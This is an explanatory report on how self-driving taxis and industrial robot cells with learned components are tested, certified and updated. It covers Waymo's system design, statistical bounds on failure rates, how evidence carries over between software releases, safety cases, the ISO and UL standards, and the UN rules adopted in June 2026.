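# Testing, certifying and updating AI in self-driving vehicles and industrial robots

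## The vehicles, the robots and the rules they must meet

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving under stated conditions. Those conditions, which include the roads, speeds and weather the system is designed for, are its operational design domain (ODD). A taxi that drives itself on city streets and pulls over in a snowstorm has an ADS. A car that steers itself while a person watches the road has driver assistance, and that person is still the driver. An industrial robot is a programmable arm, usually bolted to a factory floor, that moves parts or tools.

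Self-driving vehicles and industrial robots increasingly contain learned components, parts of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from handwritten rules. An engineer can read a handwritten rule and work out what it will do, but a learned component consists of a very large set of numbers. Engineers can learn almost nothing from reading those numbers about how the component will respond to a new camera image, so confidence in it has to come mainly from tests. Developers also replace learned components many times after the first vehicle or robot goes into use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the company Xspark AI and several universities in China, warns that evidence about one configuration may not hold after a material change. Much of the regulation of these machines deals with that problem.

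### A driverless taxi

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had about 3,000 vehicles giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. According to Waymo, lidar measures the shape of the surroundings by timing reflected laser pulses, cameras (29 on the Jaguar I-PACE) detect traffic lights and construction zones, and radar measures distance and speed in rain, fog and snow. Before starting service in a new area, the company maps it in detail, including kerbs and lane markers, and the car determines its position by matching sensor readings to that map.

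The software then uses learned components for three jobs. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates where each road user may go next, and planning selects a path and a speed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that does all three. A fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data. A slower part, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire on an otherwise clear road. A decoder turns the output of both into predictions and a proposed trajectory. The full model is too big to run in a car, so engineers train a smaller "student" model to reproduce its behaviour. Because the student drives the car, it needs its own tests even if the large model performs well.

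A separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based, like the driving system it checks. The layer tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic law with techniques that include reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward and penalty. The car also has more conventional backups for broken equipment: a second computer that can bring it to a safe stop, and duplicate steering, braking and power.

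Other developers rely more on a single "end-to-end" model, which takes in sensor data and puts out driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, thinks growing reliance on such models introduces risks. His view deserves somewhat less weight because he is talking about competitors. The design does affect how updates can be tested, because testers can compare the lists of detected objects that old and new versions produce if the software makes such lists, while a pure end-to-end model has fewer intermediate outputs to compare.

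Remote assistance staff answer requests from the car's software when it meets a confusing situation, and the software may use or reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty worldwide, with a median one-way delay of roughly 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 to those abroad. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles in the fleet, too few for each car to have a hidden remote driver. The ratio does not show how often the cars need help, and none of the seven companies answered that question when asked for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Practice also differs between companies. Tesla told the office that its staff can take over and drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. The office doubts that software reliably rejects bad advice, and cites a federal investigation in which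 a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an agent had supplied incorrect information. Safety in service therefore depends partly on staff and procedures, which a software version number does not cover.

### A factory robot cell

To be useful, a robot arm needs a gripper, sensors, a supply of parts and protection for the people nearby. The complete installation is called a robot cell. Vision Systems Design's *Robotic Bin Picking System at Penna Flame Picks Large, Heavy Industrial Parts* (2025) describes one that packs heavy, sharp-edged steel support arms, a job that workers used to do by hand. A FANUC arm carries a magnetic gripper. A 3D camera system projects a pattern of light onto the parts to measure their shape, and machine learning helps guide the arm to them. The parts caused trouble because they hid one another and had no symmetry, so the team, with help from CapSen Robotics,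 changed both the algorithms and the skids that hold the parts. Factories can often adapt a robot's surroundings in this way, but a company running self-driving taxis has to work with the streets as they are.

The system that protects people usually runs separately from the picking software. According to the University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, cells typically keep people away from the machine with fences and barriers, or with sensors such as light gates and proximity scanners. Industry EMEA describes a parts-picking cell that uses radar instead of a fence. The robot slows when someone enters an outer zone and stops at once when someone enters the inner one. In a typical cell, a safety controller, which is a small computer with simple fixed logic, reads such sensors and stops the arm regardless of what the picking software is doing. This stop is a safety function, meaning that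 its failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. If the learned picking software misjudges a part, the cell may drop it or jam, but the safety controller can still stop the arm.

That separation exists because nobody can yet show that AI-generated movements meet the safety standards for robots, according to Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation. Its researchers therefore built a system that monitors the workspace, projects visible warning zones around the machine and detects people who enter them.

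Some developers now want to use learned components in the safety functions that protect people from robots. The York guidance proposes neural networks that estimate the distance between robot and operator from camera images. Fraunhofer IKS is building a prototype that distinguishes people from automated vehicles, so that the robot doesn't have to slow down for every moving object. Such systems would save floor space and let robots work faster, but an error in the learned component could leave an arm moving at full speed beside a person, and every retraining would change a safety function.

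| Task | Driverless taxi (Waymo) | Robot cell for picking |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Learned | Learned |
| Predicting movement | Learned | Usually absent, since the parts lie still |
| Choosing a path | Learned | Usually handwritten, learned in some newer robots |
| Checking the path, protecting people | Validation layer, at least partly learned | Fixed logic as a rule, learned detection in prototypes |
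| Responding to broken equipment | Second computer, duplicate brakes and steering | Safety controller stops the arm |

### How the products change after release

Developers usually change a learned component by retraining it offline, on their own computers, and then shipping a new release (a numbered version of the software). Waymo says it uses an automated evaluator, the "Critic", to flag poor driving in the fleet's records. The company generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains on them, and runs the result in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix. Waymo deploys the result only after its safety process confirms the absence of unreasonable risk. Between releases, the model in the car stays the same. The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so a blind spot in one may recur in the others.

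A company can also change how a product behaves without changing the model, by altering its maps or operating limits. A taxi operator may open freeways to the fleet or bar it from flooded roads. A factory may raise a robot arm's speed or introduce a new part. A model that worked well under the old conditions may not work well under the new ones, though such changes look minor because they involve no retraining. Waymo uses its map as an input alongside the sensors and updates it continuously. At a UN working party in May 2023, the expert from the International Telecommunication Union warned that map updates could harm the performance of automated driving.

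A model that learned while in service, known as online learning, would adjust itself on the road or in the factory without a new release. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) warns that vehicle software may substantially rewrite itself after certification. The certificate would then be attached to a different system from the one that was certified, and if this were normal practice, approval before sale would mean very little.

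Industry describes its practice differently. When the working party discussed CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper from the associations of car part suppliers and vehicle manufacturers, France's expert welcomed the principle that developers should validate software and then freeze it. The telecommunication union's expert advised the group to consider a general ban on online learning. In September 2022, in the debate on *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from the international motoring federation, FIA, the manufacturers' expert had already accepted that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs its own approval. The world vehicle forum's guidance, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), likewise advises against updates that significantly modify certified functions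 without renewed certification. Offline retraining followed by a frozen release is therefore the norm for road vehicles. Less public information is available on robots. Fraunhofer's researchers train their robots in varied simulations beforehand, which is also offline learning, but a research project is weak evidence of what factories have installed.

### How they fail

Engineers classify failures by cause because each cause needs a different defence. The simplest cause is a broken part, such as a seized brake actuator, a dead camera or a gripper that has lost power. Engineers can estimate how quickly parts wear out, and duplicates help because two independent brakes seldom fail at the same time.

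A design error is in every copy of the product from the start. For example, a programmer may confuse two units of measurement, or the firm that builds a robot cell may set the stopping zone too short for the arm's speed. A duplicate computer running the same software makes the same mistake at the same moment, so the defence is careful development, review and testing. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers both broken parts and design errors in electronics and software.

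A system can also handle a situation badly while working as its designers intended, with no broken parts or coding errors. The International Transport Forum cites a comparison of eight pedestrian detectors in which the share of children that went undetected was 20% higher than the share of adults. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of weakness as "safety of the intended functionality". Learned components are especially prone to it, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. In these components, the weakness is also hard to distinguish from a design error, since a training set with too few children in it could count as either.

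Retraining matters most for design errors and for situations that the system handles badly, because it can remove some of these problems and introduce others. When a whole fleet receives the same release, every vehicle gets any new weakness at once. The Forum notes that crashes after an update may come in clusters, whereas simple statistical methods are based on the assumption that failures are random and independent.

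Newer standards address learned software directly. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on automated driving from design through testing to activities after deployment. It exempts systems that were in operation or under development when it was published, including fleets already carrying passengers.

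### Who approves, and who is responsible

Traditional road law regulates vehicles and drivers separately, with one set of rules for brakes and steering and another for licensing. An automated driving system (ADS) is part of the vehicle and also drives it, so a new software release both modifies the vehicle and replaces its driver with one that has not been examined.

Governments check vehicles in one of two ways. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, an authority examines a representative vehicle and its documents and must approve them before sale. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedure for fully automated vehicles. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the rules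 afterwards through investigations and, where it finds a defect, recalls.

The two systems have different weaknesses when a product keeps changing. Type approval provides an obvious point at which to check whether an updated vehicle is still the one the authority approved, but each examination covers only one version. Under self-certification, a manufacturer can release a fix without waiting for approval, but the regulator learns of a bad release from what happens on the road.

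The UN's new rules come in two versions for this reason. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. It remains a draft during a six-month objection period, which began on 30 July 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). A parallel global technical regulation is for countries with other systems. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each of these countries then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, or gives notice of why it cannot.

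A few companies share responsibility for a driverless taxi, and passengers have none for the driving. The developer of the ADS is responsible for how it drives, the fleet operator for maintenance, remote assistance and deciding where the cars go, and the vehicle manufacturer for the base vehicle. Waymo both develops the ADS and operates the fleet, using cars that other companies build. British law is designed to hold one party responsible, the Authorised Self-Driving Entity, which may be a manufacturer, a software firm or a joint venture.

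In a factory, more parties share the duties. The manufacturer supplies the robot arm, which the international robot safety standard ISO 10218 treats as partly completed machinery. An integrator, the firm that builds the arm into a working cell, must make the whole installation safe, including against misuse it can reasonably foresee (ISO, 2025). The employer must then run and maintain the cell and train the people around it. In the European Union, machinery law also requires a conformity assessment before sale, which the manufacturer carries out alone for most machines. A separate supplier may have written the picking software. When that supplier sends an update, somebody has to decide whether the integrator's original safety assessment still applies, and the contracts may not specify who.

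### The cycle and the evidence

Self-driving vehicles and industrial robots go through the same cycle many times. The developer tests a version, an authority approves it or the manufacturer certifies it, and the operator releases it and monitors its performance. Eventually a crash, a complaint or an internal review reveals a fault. The operator can then restrict the product, by closing certain roads to self-driving taxis or slowing a robot arm, or fix it with a new release. A restriction can take effect within hours, while retraining takes longer and may disrupt previously sound behaviour. Either change must be rechecked, both for the original fault and for regressions, which are cases that the earlier release handled correctly and the new one does not. Whether an authority has to approve the product again depends on the law and the size of the change.

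Six kinds of evidence bear on whether a product is safe at a given point in that cycle:

- Statistical argument works out how much trouble-free operation a product needs before anyone can put a ceiling on its failure rate.
- Audited documents, above all the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use), open the manufacturer's reasoning and procedures to an outside assessor.
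- Controlled tests, in simulation, on a track or in a trial cell, put a known version into chosen situations.
- Experiments on retrained models measure what a new version gets wrong that the old one got right.
- Service records count crashes and injuries in real use, often across several releases at once.
- Case reports follow a single fault from its discovery to its remedy, in more detail than any count gives, though mostly for faults serious enough to draw an investigator.

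## How much trouble-free operation proves a failure rate

A fleet's record without deaths sets an upper limit on its fatality rate, and the longer the record, the lower the limit.

### Three divided by the mileage

Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability r of a death, and that what happens in one mile has no effect on any other. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

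e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is therefore about three divided by n deaths per mile. The "95%" means that a fleet with a rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability also requires a judgment, from before the driving began, about how safe the fleet was likely to be.

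Kalra and Paddock made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

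A fleet that is safer than human drivers may still fail this test. At the human fatality rate, 275 million miles of driving would result in three deaths on average. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

Littlewood and Strigini described this difficulty in 1993, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Civil aviation sets a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours to confirm. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western aviation regulators accept evidence that the manufacturer followed good development practice, and do not ask for a statistical demonstration that design faults are this rare.

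The 3/n rule assumes a constant failure rate, independent miles, an unchanged system and representative roads. Lorenzo Strigini, in an email quoted in Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), thinks the RAND conclusion is right but says it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", which covers the last two. Miles driven in summer are a poor guide to winter, and a small test fleet can't sample all the regions where the product will eventually drive. Independence is also doubtful, because a car that misreads a flooded road may misread the next one too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore treats the chance of a second failure straight after a first as a separate unknown. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation as long as mishaps are rare. The assumption of an unchanged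 system can't be defended in the same way, because developers change the software on purpose.

### What an update does to the count

If the rule applies strictly, n includes only the miles the current release has driven. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo was adding 50 million driverless miles a quarter in October 2026, which is about 3.8 million a week. The table shows what a release could establish at that pace if nobody died.

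| Time in service | Fatality-free miles | Upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 23 million | 13 | 12 |
| 3 months | 50 million | 6 | 5.5 |
| 1 year | 200 million | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 16½ months | 275 million | 1.09 | 1 |

A software release used for six weeks would be retired before anyone could rule out a fatality rate twelve times that of human drivers. Six weeks is only an example, but Waymo would have to keep the same software for well over a year to reach the last row of the table.

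Waymo's total mileage is already larger than the RAND figure. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, put it above 300 million miles in October. Several generations of software drove those miles, so even if nobody had died, the bound would apply to a mixture of versions, and the current release could be better or worse than that mixture.

Fleet growth will shorten the wait. A fleet driving ten times as far each week would cover 275 million miles in about seven weeks. However long the fleet takes, a release that is only as safe as a human driver would still cause three deaths on average over that distance. Service mileage can therefore confirm that a release was safe only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

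### The same calculation for a robot

Suppose the rate at which a robot cell fails to stop for a person must be below one per million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, confirming this takes 3 million failure-free hours, or about 342 years of continuous running. A hundred identical cells could do it in about three and a half years, provided nobody changed the safety function in the meantime. If the hundred cells ran only two eight-hour shifts a day, they would need about five years.

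Hours are a rough measure here, because an hour in which nobody approaches the robot does not test whether it stops. The risk depends on how often people come too close and how often the stop then fails. Suppose the limit is one such failure per million hours. If someone enters the danger zone every hour, the limit is one failure per million entries, and engineers would need 3 million trouble-free entries to show that the stop meets it. If a fence keeps people out so well that someone enters only once in 1,000 hours, the limit is one failure per 1,000 entries. Engineers can check that with 3,000 trouble-free staged entries, which take 50 hours at one a minute. The fence therefore also makes the safety claim much easier to test. The staged entries still have to resemble real ones in clothing, posture, lighting and speed, especially if a learned component detects people.

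According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but accepts that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Waymo's mileage is public, but there seems to be no public count of the hours robots have run on each software release, so outsiders cannot work out what failure rate trouble-free operation proves for robots in service.

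### Carrying old evidence over to a new release

Restarting the count of trouble-free operation after every update would discard a lot of evidence. Most updates leave most of the product's behaviour unchanged, and developers usually test a new version before releasing it. An assessor may count the old version's record if the product will do the same job in the same conditions and there is good reason to think the new version is no worse.

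Other industries already use this premise. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the one it replaces, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao) puts "proven in use" in the same category. None of these phrases specifies how sure the assessor has to be.

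Bayesian inference can account for that doubt. An assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises the probabilities as test results arrive. When failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and few assessors can justify a complete set. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited statement that the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets a target. Of all the sets of starting probabilities that fit the statement, the assessor then uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

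*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the RAND problem. A developer aims for a vehicle 100 times safer than a human driver and is 90% confident of having built one. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the vehicle is just worse than a human driver. The odds in favour of the good vehicle start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so fatality-free driving has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. Over 69 million miles, the good vehicle has a 99% chance of causing no deaths and the bad one a 47% chance, which gives the required ratio, so the developer needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

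The driving only doubled the odds, and the rest of the final confidence came from the developer's initial confidence. If that initial confidence is 10% instead of 90%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, which is more than RAND's. If deaths occur, this method requires far more miles than RAND's classical approach. To claim a rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, a company would need about 5 billion miles by RAND's approach and 79 billion by this method.

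The initial confidence therefore needs a solid basis. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that avoid machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. This would be harder to do for Waymo's cars, because Waymo describes the layer that checks their planned paths as AI-based. The approach suits a robot cell with a fixed-logic safety controller much better. Targets for machines in restricted industrial settings can also be less strict. To show fewer than one failure per 1,000 miles, a developer who starts with the same 90% confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 miles needs under 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 by the 3/n rule.

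Zhao and colleagues then consider an update in which version B replaces version A, which has driven 69 million miles without a death. How far B has to drive depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse | Further fatality-free miles for B | Time at Waymo's current pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | 10 months |

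With one percentage point of doubt, the required driving takes up most of a six-week release. At 80% confidence, B needs far more driving than A did, because the assessor had direct grounds for trusting A's design but trusts B only by comparison with A. A longer trouble-free record for A can eventually increase the distance B must drive, because it leaves little doubt about A, and the remaining worry is that A was excellent and the update made it worse.

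Suppose that version B contains a new fault, which raises its rate to 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. An assessor who was certain that B was no worse would approve it without any driving. An assessor with 99% confidence would require 19 million miles, in which B would cause 1.9 deaths on average. B would have a 15% chance of causing none and being wrongly accepted. An assessor with 80% confidence would almost certainly catch the fault, because B would be practically unable to drive the required 170 million miles without a death. But the assessor would discover the fault through a death, which would occur after about 10 million miles on average.

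The argument depends mostly on the premise that B is no worse than A, which A's mileage cannot support. Justifying it from the developer's history of updates would, by the 3/n rule, take 300 updates in a row without a worse one to show that fewer than 1% make things worse. At one update every six weeks, that is about 35 years, and someone would have to know for certain how each one had turned out. Bishop and colleagues add that repairs to a learned system may make its failure rate go up and down without clearly improving it. In practice, confidence in an update has to come mostly from tests that compare the two versions directly and look for regressions.

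"No worse" also refers to the overall rate. An update that prevents ten deaths on freeways but causes five among cyclists satisfies the premise, though cyclists might reasonably object to the added risk.

Littlewood and colleagues show how much a small doubt can raise the expected probability of failure, even for simpler equipment. They consider a protection system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, which has some probability of failing on each demand, meaning each time it has to act. An assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the replacement is about 11%, because if either belief is wrong, the replacement might always fail. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the figure drops to about one in 1,000. More tests can't lower it further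 unless the assessor also has some confidence that the old system contains no faults at all. Such confidence would be hard to defend for a large learned component.

They also warn against giving a new system the same starting probabilities as the old one and then adding the new test results, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. This seems cautious but can be too optimistic, because an improvement may turn a fault that tests would soon expose into a rarer one that they miss. In one of their examples, the worst case after 10,000 failure-free tests is 1.4 failures per 10,000 demands, but this method gives about 0.8. Retraining could have this effect if it teaches a car to handle the common form of a situation but not the unusual ones.

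The same reasoning applies when a product moves to new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that has completed 200 failure-free scenarios in its new setting. Without evidence from the old setting, confidence in its safety is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 90%, and further scenarios from there add almost nothing. The limit depends on the initial confidence in the vehicle and on how sure the assessor is that the new setting is no harder than the old one.

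### Claiming less, for a shorter time

A regulator can decide whether a fleet may operate next year without knowing its lifetime fatality rate. Knowing that there will probably be no accident during the year may be enough. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for aircraft. An authority needs confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If they operate safely, that supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months.

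Bishop and colleagues turned this idea into a method. An assessor states a probability that the system has no design fault that could cause an accident. If the system does have such a fault, the method assumes the failure rate that makes the prediction worst, one low enough for the fault to have stayed hidden so far but high enough that it could soon cause an accident. The method then gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation that the assessor can expect to be accident-free at a chosen level of confidence.

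If an assessor is initially 92% confident that a system has no fault, a record without accidents supports 95% confidence in five times as much accident-free operation in the future. A fixed group of driverless trucks in a mine that has run for one year without an accident can therefore be trusted for the next five. If a factory keeps adding vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet accumulates operating time faster, so one accident-free year supports only about another year and five months. The method can also set the pace of a staged rollout. In another example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence and requires 90%, which allows future operation of three times the past amount. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. These 13 vehicle-months support another 39, or a little over four months for nine cars.

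Here too the result depends mostly on the initial belief, since a year of safe operation raised confidence only from 92% to 95%. An assessor who wants 95% confidence over a future period 100 times as long as the past record would need about 95% confidence at the start. Bishop and colleagues think a high probability of having no dangerous fault is plausible for simple safety monitors in controlled places such as factories and mines, where operators avoid changing critical functions. They do not expect it for cars sold to the public, although a weaker version of the method can cover the first stage of road testing.

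An update that adds a fault invalidates the calculation, because the method assumes that the probability of an accident stays the same. Five safe years with the old software are then no evidence about the following week. A company could restart the count with each release. With a release every six weeks, one safe week would then support a prediction about the other five. But the company would need new grounds for 92% confidence each time, and the first week would have no service record behind it. Risk would also accumulate across releases. If each carried the full 5% chance of an accident, a fleet would have about a 64% chance of getting through a year's releases without one.

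Whether a robot cell keeps its record of trouble-free operation after an update depends largely on which part changes. New picking software doesn't change the fixed safety controller, so the controller keeps its record as long as the arm stays within the speeds and stopping distances that engineers set the controller up for. A retrained person-detector is itself the safety function, so its count starts again from zero.

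### Counting minor events instead

Developers can reasonably reply that deaths are rare, but injuries, minor collisions and near misses are common enough to measure within the life of a release. Americans reported about 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a fleet could show that its injury rate is no higher by driving about 3.9 million miles without an injury, which Waymo's fleet drives in roughly a week. More frequent events can be measured even faster. If cars brake hard once every 1,000 miles, Waymo's fleet would record 100 cases in about four hours, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

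These figures are useful in themselves, since injuries matter and a sudden rise in hard braking is a good reason to stop a rollout. Drawing a conclusion about deaths also requires knowing what share of the minor events would end in a death, and assuming that the update left that share unchanged. An update could halve the number of near misses by making the car allow smaller gaps, while doubling the chance that each one turns fatal. The dashboard would then show an improvement even though the death rate had stayed the same.

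Bishop and colleagues call the link between such indicators and actual accidents a major unresolved concern. For example, test drivers can take over from the software less often because it has improved, or because they have come to trust it more. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) studied the trend in these takeovers over 51 months of Waymo's public road tests, while the company kept updating its software. In their later paper, Zhao and colleagues argue that such trends are valuable for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety decisions.

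Near-miss counts are least reliable for perception failures. A car that detects a pedestrian late brakes hard, which its log records. If the car never detects the pedestrian, it doesn't brake, and its log may show an uneventful trip unless it hits someone. A robot's log has the same gap, because it records when the robot stopped for a person but not when it failed to detect one. To find these cases, a developer needs a second source of information, such as an independent sensor or a person reviewing the video.

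## Safety cases, audits and approval for automated driving

An authority that has to decide whether to approve a vehicle before deployment can't wait for it to build up mileage in service, so it relies largely on documents. The manufacturer sets out why the vehicle is safe, and assessors examine both the reasoning and the organisation that produced it.

### A safety case for one situation

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is small enough to support with evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, which also requires developers to look for "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might be wrong. The developer has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

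In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights stop flashing. A developer might claim that its driverless taxi stays stopped for as long as the lights flash. If the software handles detection, prediction and planning separately, the developer can support that claim with three smaller ones, one for each function.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
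|---|---|---|
| Detection: the taxi recognises a school bus and its flashing lights | Results on labelled recordings of buses by day, at night and in rain | The recordings include few older buses |
| Prediction: the software expects that people may cross while the lights flash, even if none are visible | Replays of real bus stops, comparing predictions with what people did | Hardly any of the recorded children ran |
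| Planning: when the software knows that the lights are flashing, it keeps the taxi still | Simulated and track tests with many arrangements of traffic | No test had the taxi already beside the bus when the lights came on |

If a truck stops between the taxi and the bus, the detector finds no flashing lights, which is correct for what the cameras can see. The planner then applies its rule for a bus without flashing lights, and the taxi drives off while children are crossing. The main claim is false even though all three sub-claims may be true, because the argument depends on the assumption that the lights stay in view. Once someone has written that assumption down, engineers can test it or change the software to remember the lights.

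People can also undermine a safety case, as in the Waymo incident that Senator Markey's office cited, where a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. A safety case that covered only the software would have missed that possibility.

Doubt also adds up in a sound argument. Suppose tests show, with 95% confidence, that each of the three components fails at no more than one bus stop in 1,000. If the failures happen at different stops, the taxi could drive off too early at up to three stops in 1,000. A method that gives a wrong limit 5% of the time could also, when used three times, give at least one wrong limit up to 15% of the time. A complete safety case has far more than three claims, and Chen and colleagues list measuring confidence among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not solved.

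### What each standard adds

Five standards shape most safety cases for automated driving. Each would add something different to the school bus example.

| Standard | Subject | Contribution to the school bus case |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Broken parts and design errors in electronics and software | Evidence that the taxi stays stopped if its main computer fails |
| ISO 21448 | Weaknesses of a system that works as designed | A search for situations such as hidden lights or low sun |
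| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI components | Checks that the training and test images cover the buses the taxi will meet |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | The whole ADS | An overall argument that needs no driver to step in |
| UL 4600 | The safety case itself | A list of topics to address, and independent assessment |

ISO 26262 arranges development in a V. Engineers write requirements and designs down one side, then work up the other, testing the product against each of them. This scheme suits a learned detector poorly because the detector has no complete written specification to test against. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the problem partly by having developers check the data. As Chen and colleagues describe it, developers identify hazards specific to the AI's behaviour, define the limits of the AI component, validate the quality and coverage of the data, and monitor the model in use.

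ISO/TS 5083 brings the other ISO documents together for automation at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system prompts them, while a Level 4 system does not need anyone to take over within its ODD. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, specifies what a safety case has to address but does not set pass/fail criteria for driving performance.

A company could follow all five documents and still have a weak safety case. None of them specifies, for example, how many times a self-driving taxi may wrongly pass a school bus. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification and ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification, labels that ISO gives to documents that have not gone through the full process for an international standard. Chen and colleagues consider it difficult to rely on standards alone for end-to-end driving models, because validated standards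 for such new technology are lacking.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 on 24 June 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that work on the global regulation took roughly ten years. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheeled vehicles.

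The World Forum has voted for Regulation No. 185, but according to the United Nations notification, it takes effect only when the objection period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object. The GTR binds a country only after that country writes it into its own law.

In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This account comes from GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks these negotiations.

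UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, requires a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour to stay about 27 metres behind the vehicle ahead, a distance that testers can measure directly. It also forbids the system from causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, but no single test can show that it complies. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls requirements without a fixed metric "soft". For these, the manufacturer shows how the system responds in relevant scenarios and argues from quantified evidence that the response is good enough. The new rules extend this approach to most of the driving task.

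An auditor examines the company's **safety management system**, which is how it controls safety from development through to vehicles in service. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) says the duties also extend to suppliers and software developers. In the school bus example, an auditor might ask who can block a release after a failed bus test, how a complaint from a school district reaches the engineers, and whether past records show that staff followed the procedure. A well-run system makes mistakes less likely, but it doesn't show that the current release stops for buses.

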